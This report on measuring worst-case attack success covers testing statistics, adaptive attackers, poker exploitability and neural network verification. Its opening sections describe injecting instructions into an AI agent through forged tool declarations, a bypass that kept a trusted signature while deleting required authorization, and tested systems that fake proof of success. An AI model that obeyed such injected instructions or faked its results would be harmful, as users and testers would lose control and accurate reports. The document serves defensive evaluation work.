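Exposing a weak defence therefore takes few tests. If k of 256 configurations work and the tester runs them in random order, the first success comes after 257/(k + 1) tests on average. That is about ten tests if 26 configurations work and about 129 if only one does. If none works, the tester has to run all 256.

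Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, ran a search of this kind against an AI agent. The attacker could forge the declarations that describe the agent's tools, with 256 possible forgeries for each of eight dangerous tools. At three weaker levels of defence, the search needed only 30, 30 and 44 configurations in total across the eight tools. With the full defence, it ran all 256 configurations for each of seven tools and found no successful forgery; the agent could legitimately use the eighth tool.

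A run that stops early doesn't show how many configurations work, and it may not show the worst outcome. If attacks can succeed to different degrees, such as by stealing more or less money, a tester looking for the worst case can stop early only after finding an outcome that no attack could exceed, such as an empty account.

### Defences that behave randomly

If a defence can respond differently to the same attack, one failed run doesn't show that a configuration always fails. The zero-success formula for random samples also applies to repeated runs of one configuration, provided each run starts fresh. To show with 95% confidence that a configuration succeeds no more than 1% of the time, the tester needs 299 runs without a success. Testing 256 configurations would take 299 × 256 = 76,544 runs. A limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 runs per configuration, or 766,720 in all.

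Running 256 tests would normally call for a statistical correction, because each test is another chance to be wrong. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes a trial that counts a drug as effective if it improves either pain or physical function. A useless drug then has two chances to appear effective. The common Bonferroni method compensates by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests.

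The rule "zero successes anywhere" needs no such correction. For the tester to be wrong, at least one configuration must succeed more than 1% of the time yet have no successes in its own 299 runs. The probability of that is less than 5%, and the other 255 configurations must also have no successes, which can only lower the probability of a mistake. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains the general principle that when every test must pass, the researcher has only one chance to reach the joint conclusion wrongly. Medical statisticians apply it to trials in which a drug has to work on all of several measures. *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* gives each measure the full permitted error rate, with no adjustment.

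The rule is stricter than it needs to be. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives the example of two independent tests that each have an error rate of α. If neither effect is real, both tests pass by luck with probability α², or 0.25% when α is 5%. This strictness means that a good defence can fail. Suppose every configuration succeeds one time in 10,000, far below the 1% limit. The 76,544 runs would still produce about eight successes on average, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 2,000.

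A tester who sees a few successes and certifies only the configurations that had none needs to correct for the number of configurations tested. Suppose all 256 configurations succeed just over 1% of the time. Each has almost a 5% chance of 299 runs without a success, so the tester will wrongly certify about 13 of them. A tester who wants upper limits for all 256 configurations to hold at once needs the same correction. With Bonferroni's correction, the permitted error for each configuration is 0.05/256, and a configuration needs 850 runs without a success to get a limit of 1%, or 217,600 runs for all 256.

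Testers who expect occasional successes can decide beforehand to accept at most one per configuration and run each configuration 473 times. This gives the same 1% limit with 121,088 runs in total. They don't need a correction for multiple tests, because every configuration still has to pass.

Sometimes a tester can remove all the randomness. Iyer and Suresh Babu replaced the language model with a program that obeys every injected instruction it can carry out. The program always behaves the same way, so repeating a run would add no new information.

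### Mistakes in judging success

All of these calculations assume that the tester recognises a successful attack. A missed success can make the result look clean by hiding the only configuration that works. A false alarm is usually less serious, because someone can review the recorded success and reject it.

Automated judges make both mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four of them with human labels on 596 language model responses. A classifier trained for the job caught 97% of the responses that people had labelled harmful. Three small, general-purpose chat models with a grading prompt caught 65%, 17% and 6%. Gao didn't tune the prompts, so their wording may explain some of the misses. If a list contained exactly one working attack and the tester ran it once, the judge that caught 17% would report a clean result 83% of the time.

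More runs can make up for a judge's misses if they occur at random, but not if the judge always misses a particular kind of answer. With a judge that catches 65% of successes, an attack that works 1% of the time produces a recorded success in 0.65% of runs, so the tester needs about 460 clean runs per configuration instead of 299. With the 6% judge, the tester needs about 5,100.

False alarms matter more as the list of attacks gets longer. At a rate of one per thousand runs, the 76,544 runs above would produce about 77 false alarms, and someone would have to check each one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four published judges on responses to attacks, using 6,642 human labels, and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the study provides evidence about false alarms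 but not about how often that judge missed a harmful answer. A tester who checks only the flagged runs can't learn how often their own judge misses one either.

When an attack has a concrete effect, such as a payment, checking for that effect is safer. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, examined 15 rules that a security-testing program used to confirm that an attack had worked. The tested system could fake a success under nine of the rules, all of which relied on text or structure that the system itself had written. The other six used evidence such as a secret chosen by the tester or a fresh look at the server's data. When Fujiyama and Shamim moved the deciding evidence to a channel the attacker couldn't write to, the share of forgeries that succeeded fell from 97% to 0%. However, the protection failed if the scanned machine was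 itself the adversary.

They studied fake successes, but a rule that relies on the tested system's own account could also miss real ones. An agent might write "I did not send the money" after sending it. A success test can also be too narrow. If it counts only a transfer of exactly $1,000, it will record a transfer of $999 as a failed attack.

### Attackers who react

So far each configuration has been a fixed choice. Many attackers make several moves and see a reply after each one, so they can use the replies to decide what to do next.

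An attacker who knows a deterministic defence gains nothing by reacting to its replies. The attacker can work out every reply in advance, so a plan such as "if the filter blocks this, try that" can only follow one branch. The moves on that branch form a fixed sequence with the same result, so a tester who runs every fixed sequence has also covered every reactive plan.

When a system involves chance and hidden information, testing every fixed plan can miss the best attack. Suppose a service picks one of two codes at random for each session, and a wrong code locks the account. The attacker can first send a probe that reveals the code but has a 10% chance of locking the account. A fixed plan that skips the probe and sends one of the codes works 50% of the time, and one that sends the probe and then a code chosen beforehand works 45% of the time. A tester who ran only these fixed plans would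 report a worst case of 50%, but an attacker who sends the probe and then uses the code it reveals succeeds 90% of the time.

The number of reactive strategies grows very quickly with the number of moves. With three yes/no moves, there are 2³ = 8 fixed sequences. If the attacker gets a yes/no reply after each move, a strategy has to specify a first move, a second move for each of the two possible replies, and a third move for each of the four possible pairs of replies. These seven choices give 2⁷ = 128 strategies. The last reply doesn't add any because no move follows it. With ten moves, there are 1,024 fixed sequences, and the number of strategies has 308 digits.

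A tester can avoid listing them by using backward induction, which starts at the last move and works towards the first, keeping only the best option at each position. In the example with the codes, an attacker who knows the code at the last move always succeeds, and one who doesn't succeeds half the time. One step earlier, probing gives a 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 chance of success and skipping the probe gives 0.5, so the best response is to probe and the worst-case success rate is 90%. For three yes/no moves with replies, the method examines 21 positions, counting every combination of earlier moves and replies. For ten moves it examines 349,525, which is easy for an ordinary computer. However, the tester needs to know the probability of each reply.

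A list of fixed sequences is still useful if every one of them has exactly zero chance of success, because then no reactive strategy can succeed either. A reactive strategy that sometimes succeeds must do so through some particular series of moves, and an attacker who made those same moves without looking at the replies would also sometimes succeed. The guarantee is weaker if each sequence has up to a 1% chance of success. In the three-move case, a reactive strategy can follow any of four sequences, depending on the first two replies, so its chance of success is only guaranteed to be at most 4%.

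In some problems, even the positions are too numerous to examine one by one. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, Tan, Chin and Ling (2026) studied an attacker who breaks through a network of security controls. Each attempt may fail, repeated failures can lock the attacker out of a control, and the attacker may switch to another route at any time. They proved that, for networks built by joining parts end to end or side by side, the best attacker always tries the available control with the highest score on a certain index. Because the index can be computed efficiently, an evaluator can find the best attack without listing every strategy.

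But the calculation has to use the right network. In one of their examples, the attacker can take a slow but certain route or break one control that opens 20 quick alternatives. If a tester treats these alternatives as 20 separate routes, each with its own copy of the first control, the slow route looks best. It scores 0.082 on their measure, which rewards faster attacks, while the true best response scores 0.177, so the simplified model would understate the worst case by more than half.

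### Systems that remember

A complete list of single moves can still miss attacks that take several moves. Suppose a spam filter loosens its checks on a sender after two harmless messages. If a tester sends each forbidden spelling from a new account, the filter blocks them all. But a spammer who sends two harmless messages first can then get the advertisement through. The filter's response depends on earlier messages, so the tester has to cover sequences of messages, or at least every state those sequences can produce.

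*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) does this for a small computer network and then trains an attacker on the same model. The network has a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. Each machine is clean, compromised, detected, isolated or destroyed, and the attacker and defender take turns. The attacker can spread from one machine to a linked one or destroy a compromised machine, but can use the destroy action at most twice. The defender has to keep at least three machines running and must never let the database and the backup be compromised or destroyed at the same time. The model has 150,000 positions, counting whose turn it is and the records needed to track these rules.

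Hsain and Almuhammadi solved the game backwards. They began by marking as lost the 100,000 positions that already break one of the defender's two rules. Then they added to the lost positions each one where it is the attacker's turn and at least one allowed move leads to a lost position, and each one where it is the defender's turn and every allowed move does. They repeated this until there was nothing left to add, with four rounds adding 19,238, 6,392, 256 and 384 positions. The remaining 23,730 are safe, including the starting position, in which the attacker holds only the gateway. A defender who always moves to a safe position can therefore keep both rules forever, whatever the attacker does within the model.

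Of the 26,270 positions added during the calculation, 7,032 are two to four moves from a violation. A tester who looked only one move ahead would have called those positions safe, although the attacker can force a win from all of them. Looking two moves ahead isn't always enough either. When Hsain and Almuhammadi removed a forgotten link between the gateway and the workstation, the number of lost positions changed only at depths of three and four moves.

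They solved five versions of the problem, with different links and rules, and the defender could hold the starting position in all of them. Then they used reinforcement learning to train an attacker and a defender against each other. Neither could leave the safe region, so the training couldn't produce a violation, and they measured how many machines stayed clean. The average was 22.7% with many extra links and 80.7% with the forgotten link removed, although the two versions had almost the same number of safe positions. A guarantee covers only the success test it was made for, and a network can satisfy both of the defender's rules while most of its machines aren't clean.

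The clean-machine figures aren't guarantees, since a better-trained attacker or defender might change them, and they can mislead if training stops too soon. Removing the limit on destroy actions gives the attacker more options, so it can't help a defender who faces the best possible attacker. In the exact solution, removing it reduced the number of safe positions from 23,730 to 20,526. Yet for more than half of the 3,000 training episodes, the defender kept more machines clean against the attacker with no limit. Hsain and Almuhammadi attribute this to the unrestricted attacker spending more of its random moves early in training on actions that didn't reduce the number of clean machines. A tester who stopped after 1,000 episodes could have concluded that giving the attacker more power made the network safer.

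### Testing a redesign on the same list

When a test finds a successful attack, developers usually change the defence and test it again. If they use the same random sample each time, the results soon become too optimistic. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a defence, each of which lets through 5% of all attacks, and tests them on a random sample of 50 attacks. Each version has a 7.7% chance of stopping all 50, so on average about eight of the 100 will look perfect. If the developer picks one of those and reports an attack success rate of 0%, the result is due to luck, because that version still lets through 5% of all attacks. A developer can also get a misleading result unintentionally, by changing the defence to block whichever attacks in the sample get through.

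Fujiyama and Shamim ran into a mild form of this problem. They used a theory about which confirmation rules an attacker could fake to make predictions for 16 new rules, which they recorded before attacking them. Thirteen predictions were right. After one of the wrong predictions, they widened their definition of what the attacker could do, and under the new definition all 16 were right. They report both scores, but only the 13 is based on a definition chosen without using results from these rules.

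Reusing a full list of attacks doesn't weaken its guarantee. If each configuration always gives the same outcome and the developer reruns them all after every change, a version that any configuration can beat will never pass. Even a defence that just blocked a stored list of all 256 configurations would be secure against them. Iyer and Suresh Babu relied on this. Their search found that an attacker could beat an early version of their defence by keeping a trusted signature on a tool's description while deleting the authorization the tool required. They redesigned the check, reran the list and found no successful attack. Their claim covers only the attacks on the list, so it holds even though the list helped them design the new version. They had to rerun every configuration because a change that blocks one attack can let another through.

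If the defence behaves randomly, passing can again depend on luck. A version with one attack configuration that succeeds slightly more than 1% of the time still has almost a 5% chance of getting through 299 runs without a successful attack. A developer who tries 20 such versions, with new runs each time, could have up to a 64% chance of at least one passing. Dividing the 5% among 20 planned versions would keep the overall error rate at 5%, but would require 597 runs per configuration instead of 299.

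Repeated redesign also makes a clean result weaker evidence about attacks that aren't on the list. If a defence stops all 256 configurations before its developers have seen any of them, that is some evidence that the design works more generally. If they have patched it until it stops all 256, the evidence is much weaker, because the patches may work only against those attacks. To test whether the defence stops other attacks, the developers need attacks they didn't use during the redesign.

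## Exact worst-case measurement in poker

Poker researchers have tested the same programs in tournaments, against whichever opponents enter, and by calculating their exact worst case. The worst case is a program's result against its best response, the opponent strategy that wins the most from it. Here the program's fixed strategy is the defence, and the perturbation space is every strategy the rules allow an opponent to play. Researchers have calculated the exact worst case for one version of poker that people play for money, and it often doesn't match the tournament results.

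### Exploitability in a three-card game

A simplified version of Kuhn poker, a standard textbook game, is small enough to work out by hand. Two players each put one chip in the pot. The caller always holds the queen, while the bettor receives the king or the jack with equal probability and keeps it hidden. The bettor can check or bet one more chip. If the bettor checks, the higher card wins the pot. If the bettor bets, the caller can match the chip and compare cards, or fold and give up the pot.

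The bettor can't do better than to bet every king, so the only open question for the bettor is b, the probability of bluffing with a jack. The caller chooses c, the probability of calling a bet. On average, the bettor wins this many chips per hand:

(c + 2b − 3bc) / 2

A bettor who bluffs a third of the time wins an average of 1/3 of a chip per hand, whatever the caller does. A caller who calls two thirds of the time loses no more than that on average, whatever the bettor does, so 1/3 is the value of the game. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

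Exploitability is the amount a strategy σ loses to its best response beyond the value of the game, v:

exploitability of σ = v − [min over opponent strategies τ of u(σ, τ)]

Here u is the average winnings of the player using σ. A bettor who never bluffs earns nothing against a caller who always folds, so the bettor's exploitability is 1/3. A caller who always folds loses one chip per hand to a bettor who always bluffs, which is 2/3 of a chip more than necessary. A caller who always calls has an exploitability of 1/6.

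Suppose these callers play a tournament against the bettor who bluffs a third of the time. With b = 1/3, the formula gives 1/3 for every c, so the caller who always folds, the caller who always calls and the perfect caller all get the same score. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *OpenHoldem* with rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses at random ties with one who always plays rock.

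In larger games the value v may be unknown, but players usually swap seats after each hand, so the values of the two seats cancel. A program's exploitability is the average of what the best responses to it win in the two seats. If a program never bluffs as the bettor and always folds as the caller, the best responses win 0 chips against the bettor and 1 chip against the caller, so its exploitability is 1/2 a chip per hand.

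### Making the exact calculation affordable

In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and up to five public cards follow in stages, with four rounds of betting. The limit version fixes the size of each bet and caps the number of raises. Before each hand, one player must put in a "big blind" and the other a "small blind" of half that size. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. A program that always folds loses 1,000 mbb in one seat and 500 in the other, an average of 750. By a common rule of thumb, a professional aims to win at least 50 mbb.

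Opponents have too many possible strategies to test one at a time. Even Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, has more than 10⁸⁶ strategies that don't randomize. Backward induction avoids testing each one, but hidden cards complicate it because an opponent has to choose one action against every hand the program might hold. The calculation weights each of those hands by how often the program would have reached that point with it. In the three-card game, if the bettor always bets, an opponent holding the queen is equally likely to face a king or a jack. Calling then breaks even on average and folding loses a chip, so the best response is to call.

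Two-player limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states by one count, and visiting each once would take ten years at three billion per second. In 2011, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues reduced the time to just over a day in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*.

Most of the speedup came from walking through a smaller tree that records only the bets and the public cards, which both players can see. At each point in this tree, a player can have any of up to 1,326 private hands. The program's action probabilities can't depend on its opponent's hidden hand, so they can be looked up once and reused for every hand the opponent might have. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

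The final hands can also be scored more quickly. With five public cards on the table, each player has 1,081 possible hands, which makes over a million pairs to compare. If the hands are sorted by strength, one pass up the list with running totals gives the probability that each hand wins, ties or loses. A correction removes the pairs in which both players would hold the same card. This made the calculation 7.7 times faster.

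A two of hearts and a two of spades are equivalent until later cards distinguish them, and treating such cases as one also made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This works only if the program plays equivalent hands the same way. The tree also splits into 24,570 parts that separate processors can solve at the same time. Solving them all took 76 days of processor time, which 72 processors completed in a little over a day.

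Each of these steps is exact, so the result is the same as if the calculation had visited every state, and it accounts for every opponent strategy without listing them. For one simple program, which always raises, an earlier independent calculation gave the same exploitability.

### Tournament winners and their worst cases

Johanson and colleagues measured more than three dozen strategies, including seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table shows each program's exploitability and its result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entrant, both in mbb per hand.

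| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | n/a | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper finished ahead of two programs that were less than half as exploitable. PULPO won a separate event that ranked programs by their total winnings, although a best response wins 399 mbb against it. Its designers accepted greater exploitability in exchange for winning more from weak opponents. That tradeoff is sensible if the program will only meet that year's entrants, but not if an opponent has studied it.

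Exact measurement also revealed a problem in how developers built these programs. Limit hold'em was too large to solve directly, so they solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands together and used that solution in the real game. As Johanson and colleagues ran the solver for longer, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the real game it fell quickly and then slowly rose. A developer who tested only the simplified game would have missed that rise.

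Even the best program in the table was exploitable for more than two and a half times the professional's target of 50. Johanson and colleagues add that an opponent who didn't know the whole strategy in advance would be unlikely to win that much. Exploitability is the most any opponent can win on average, and most opponents will win less.

### Solving limit hold'em

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reported a strategy with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand, calculated exactly using Johanson's method. The program, Cepheus, learned the strategy by playing against itself. At each decision it tracked the regret for each action, meaning how much better that action would have done than the strategy it was using, and it shifted towards the actions with the most regret. It went through the whole game 1,579 times, which took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor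 cores.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because a lifetime of play couldn't reliably distinguish this strategy from a perfect one. They imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, using the best response and never making a mistake. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the threshold at 95% confidence is:

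1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds

This rounds to 1 mbb, just above the 0.986 that Cepheus reached. Over that lifetime the perfect opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, but the standard deviation from luck is about 39,000, so there is at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind. An opponent who played many more hands could detect the weakness. Calling the game "solved" therefore assumes a limit of one human lifetime of play, though the 0.986 measurement holds for any number of hands.

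Matches can't measure anything this small. In an extended version of the paper, Bowling and colleagues (2017) put the 95% margin of error for a 100,000-hand match at 31 mbb. Narrowing it to 1 mbb would take about 96 million hands.

Cepheus also played a million hands against each of several older programs, playing each hand twice so that both sides got the same cards. Polaris, from 2008, lost 22.2 mbb per hand to Cepheus and had an exploitability of 235. Hyperborean 2009 lost only 18.9, but its exploitability was 441. Its developers had used a method that allowed a more detailed model of the game but gave no guarantee about the worst case. The newer program looked slightly better than the older one against a nearly perfect opponent, although its worst case was almost twice as bad.

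### No-limit hold'em and a simple searching opponent

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips. This raises the number of decision points from about 10¹⁴ to more than 10¹⁶⁰, far too many for an exact calculation. Until 2016, researchers judged no-limit programs mainly by tournaments, and the leaders looked very close. In the 2016 competition, every match between the top three was decided by at most 24 mbb per hand.

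Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested no-limit poker programs against an opponent they called local best response. This opponent has access to the program's strategy but can't see its cards. It starts by treating all the program's possible hands as equally likely. Each time the program acts, it updates these probabilities according to how often the program would take that action with each hand. It then picks the fold, call or bet with the highest expected winnings, assuming nobody will bet again. Because it plays by the rules of poker, its winnings are a lower bound on the program's worst-case loss.

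The competition's second- and third-place programs, Slumbot and Act1, lost about 4,000 and 3,300 mbb per hand to this opponent. Both would have lost far less by folding every hand. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but the search found a larger weakness in Slumbot.

The result depended heavily on how Lisý and Bowling set up the search. When local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes in all four rounds, it won only 574 mbb from a 2014 version of Hyperborean. When it could use them only in the last two rounds, it won 4,675 mbb. Because local best response looks only one action ahead, it bet too early, and Hyperborean folded hands in which it would have lost more later. A tester who ran only the four-round version might have thought Hyperborean was safer than a program that folds every hand.

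Local best response can lose to an exploitable program. Lisý and Bowling tested it against a program that distinguished every hand but whose strategy covered only a few bet sizes. When local best response could use only those sizes, it lost 536 mbb per hand, although a true best response with the same restriction would have won 90. It won 2,403 mbb per hand when it could use other sizes.

### DeepStack

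Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) describe DeepStack, a poker program that solves the part of the game just ahead at each decision, rather than storing a strategy for a simplified game. It uses a neural network to estimate the value of the positions beyond that part. In nearly 45,000 hands against 33 professional players, it won 492 mbb per hand. Local best response lost at least 350 mbb per hand to it in every setting Moravčík and colleagues tried.

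The DeepStack paper offers two explanations. Finding DeepStack's weaknesses may require an opponent that looks further ahead, or DeepStack may be much less exploitable than earlier programs. The paper says that the experiments "do not prove that DeepStack is flawless".

The first explanation should be taken seriously because local best response lost heavily to the program that distinguished every hand, even though that program had a real weakness. Extra bet sizes exposed the weakness, but local best response with 56 bet sizes still lost 775 mbb per hand to DeepStack. DeepStack therefore probably lacks the large, easily found weaknesses of its predecessors. The test gives no upper limit on how much it could lose to a better opponent.

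Moravčík and colleagues also prove a limit on exploitability that shrinks as the network's estimates improve and the program spends longer on each decision. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes when it looks ahead, and the researchers acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover this shortcut. The version that beat the professionals therefore had neither an exact measurement of its exploitability nor a proven limit on it.

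### Opponents that learn

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker. A more general method is to hold the program fixed and train another program to beat it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, did this by combining reinforcement learning with search.

In two games small enough to calculate the exact answer, the trained opponents won between 86% and nearly 100% of the possible winnings. In a version of hold'em with few betting options, a program that acts at random loses 8.80 big blinds per hand to its best response. The trained opponent won 8.71 of these and local best response won 5.69. A program that always calls loses 2.33 big blinds per hand to its best response, of which local best response won 2.31 and the trained opponent only 1.61. Without the exact answers, a tester wouldn't have known how much either method had missed.

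Learning can also fail because the opponent never wins and so gets no signal to learn from. Timbers and colleagues think this happened in chess, where their method beat a program taken from early in its training but not the same program after further training. The later program was still fairly weak and couldn't beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine, so the method's failure to beat it is poor evidence that it had no weaknesses.

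In Go, a trained opponent reliably beat a strong program by exploiting how it handled the end of the game. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win, but the software's scoring rules left those stones on the board, so the opponent won. Whether this counts as a weakness depends on which rules the program will play under.

Researchers now also use trained opponents to track a program's progress. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that opponents trained against a Liar's Poker program won about 1.0 units per round from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones. The program may have become harder to beat, or its remaining weaknesses may have become harder to learn, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

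Exact exploitability can now be calculated for more games, though not the largest. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released exact exploitability calculations for five large games and used them to compare more than 7,000 training runs. Researchers had spent a decade developing specialized training methods for games with hidden information because they thought simpler methods failed there, but the specialized methods did no better in this comparison. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes head-to-head play as the standard measure for games too large for exact calculation.

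No-limit hold'em is one of those games. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) trained a program for four days and played it against a recent version of Slumbot for 900,000 hands. It won by 13.5 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 36.7, so the two were about level. Local best response lost about 1,620 mbb per hand to the new program, but had won about 4,000 from the 2016 Slumbot. Kubíček and colleagues also trained opponents in a simpler game, and some of the exploitability estimates were negative. True exploitability can't be negative, so those opponents fell short of the best response.

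Agents outside poker can also do worse against targeted opponents than against ordinary ones. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) adapts local best response to competitive Pokémon battles. One of its agents was level with a set of fixed opponents but lost to an opponent that knew its strategy, whichever way the agent selected its moves.

### Why the limit hold'em result applies to real play

The limit hold'em calculation applies to real play because the rules list every legal action, the deck fixes the probability of every card, and success is measured in chips. Cepheus's strategy is a stored table of probabilities that doesn't change during play. Any bluff, trap or change of style consists of legal actions, so the calculation already covers it. Even a new way of playing can't win more than 0.986 mbb per hand on average from Cepheus.

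The calculation assumes that the opponent knows the complete strategy but stays within the rules, and so can't see the program's cards, predict its random choices, mark the deck or tamper with the computer. The calculation also assumes that the software plays the strategy in the table.

The three-card game shows how much one of these exclusions can matter. The bettor who bluffs a third of the time has an exploitability of zero and wins 1/3 of a chip per hand against any caller who can't see the bettor's card. A caller who can see it will fold to every king and call every bluff, and the same bettor then loses 1/6 of a chip per hand.

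## Ways to cover a perturbation space too large to list

A perturbation space can be finite and still be far too large to test one member at a time. *Robust Encodings* (Jones et al., 2020) gives an example in which an attacker may make one typo in each word. The attacker can insert, delete or replace a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, but cannot change the first or last letter. Counting the correct spelling, "the" has 78 forms, "movie" has 182, "was" has 78 and "miserable" has 390, so "the movie was miserable" has 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320 variants. At a thousand variants per second, testing them all would take five days. The film reviews in the study have about 10⁹⁷ variants on average, too many for any computer to test.

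A tester can still cover spaces like these in four ways, each with a drawback: merging attacks that have the same effect, reasoning about whole sets of attacks at once, testing a simpler stand-in for the system, or restricting the attacker to small changes.

### Merging attacks that have the same effect

If two attacks are certain to produce the same result, testing one of them is enough. Poker researchers use this when they merge hands that differ only in suit. A language model may respond differently to two typos of the same word, such as "moive" and "mvie", so a tester can't merge them directly. Jones and colleagues therefore added a step before the model that replaces every word with a code, with codes designed so that most typos of a word get the same code.

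They started with 100,000 common English words and linked any two that a typo could turn into the same string. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut", so a reader who sees only "aut" can't tell which word the writer meant. In the simplest version, all words connected by links form one group, and the group's most common word serves as its code. A misspelling gets the code of the most common word it could have come from. A string that couldn't have come from any of the 100,000 words gets a special code.

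To test a sentence, the tester lists the codes that each word's typos can produce. If the four words of a sentence can produce 1, 2, 1 and 3 codes, there are six coded sentences, and the tester runs the classifier on all six. If the classifier gets all six right, it gets every misspelled variant right, because each variant is turned into one of the six before it reaches the classifier. For 66% of the film reviews, all the variants turned into a single coded sentence.

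Following every link makes some groups too large. "At" and "about" each share a typo with the rare word "abet", so all three words get the same code and the classifier can't tell them apart, even though "at" and "about" have no typo in common. The better version starts with each word in its own group and merges two groups only if the gain in consistency outweighs the loss of information. Some typos of "abet" then get different codes, which leaves the tester with a few more coded sentences to run.

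This version had an average robust accuracy of 71.3% across six language tasks. A beam search that kept the five most promising partial attacks at each step gave an estimate of 73.4%, so it missed successful attacks on about 2% of inputs. Jones and colleagues counted the 0.009% of test inputs with more than 10,000 coded sentences as successful attacks without testing them. This can only make the 71.3% slightly too low, so it is still a valid guarantee.

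The coded version was less accurate on text without deliberate typos, scoring 76.1% compared with 86.2% for an ordinary classifier. But the ordinary classifier's accuracy dropped to 6.6% under the beam search. By these figures, the coded version would be right more often overall if attackers wrote more than about one input in seven.

Giving every variant of a word the same code harms the classifier less for some attacks than for others. If the attacker may only rearrange the inner letters of each word, the code can be the first letter, the inner letters in alphabetical order and the last letter. Every scramble of a word then gets the same code, so the attack can't change the prediction, and accuracy is 81.4% with or without it. The classifier loses only the ability to distinguish words such as "form" and "from", which share a code.

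### Reasoning about whole sets of inputs

Merging works here because Jones and colleagues designed the system for it. For other neural networks, a verifier can calculate what the network does to a whole range of inputs at once.

A tiny example network has one input, x, which the attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1. It has two ReLU neurons, each of which outputs 0 if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. The first neuron receives x, the second receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. The attack succeeds if the sum is more than 1.5.

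Interval bounds replace each number in the calculation with a range. Each neuron's input is between −1 and 1, so each output is between 0 and 1, and the sum is between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct, but they don't rule out a sum above 1.5 because the calculation treats the neurons as independent. The neurons actually depend on the same x and can't both be large at once.

The verifier can solve this by splitting it into two cases. If x is 0 or more, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. The two cases cover every x, so the verifier has proved, without testing individual inputs, that no attack succeeds.

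Modern verifiers need fewer cases because they carry formulas through the network as well as ranges. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the example of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, where both inputs are between −1 and 1. Each expression ranges from −2 to 2, so interval bounds put their sum between −4 and 4. Adding the formulas gives 2x₁, which stays between −2 and 2. In deep networks, this lost precision builds up from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds instead for part of the calculation, the computed bounds moved by 4 to 6 units in a four-layer network and by at least 750 in a six-layer one.

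Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, since they couldn't clear the safe two-neuron network. With case splitting and unlimited time, a verifier can be both sound and complete. Szász and colleagues point out that a heuristic search is complete but not sound if the tester declares a network safe whenever the search finds no attack. Every safe network will pass, because there is no attack to find, but so will some unsafe ones. A guarantee needs soundness, while incompleteness only leaves some safe inputs undecided.

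### How large a network can be

Case splitting can take a very long time because each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. Thirty such neurons allow about a billion cases, and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers rarely need to check that many, since good bounds often settle many cases at once.

However, there is strong reason to doubt that any method is fast for every network. A ReLU network can compute any logical formula built from "and", "or" and "not". A fast way to find attacks on all such networks would also be a fast way to check whether a formula can be made true, a problem with no known fast solution. Marro and Lombardi proved that attacks on classifiers are this hard even when the inputs have a fixed number of bits, so a finite perturbation space doesn't help. Their result concerns the hardest networks, and the ones people train may be easier.

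The best evidence on what verifiers can do in practice comes from their annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for the largest network, VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these properties allowed changes to a single pixel, and others allowed small changes to the whole image.

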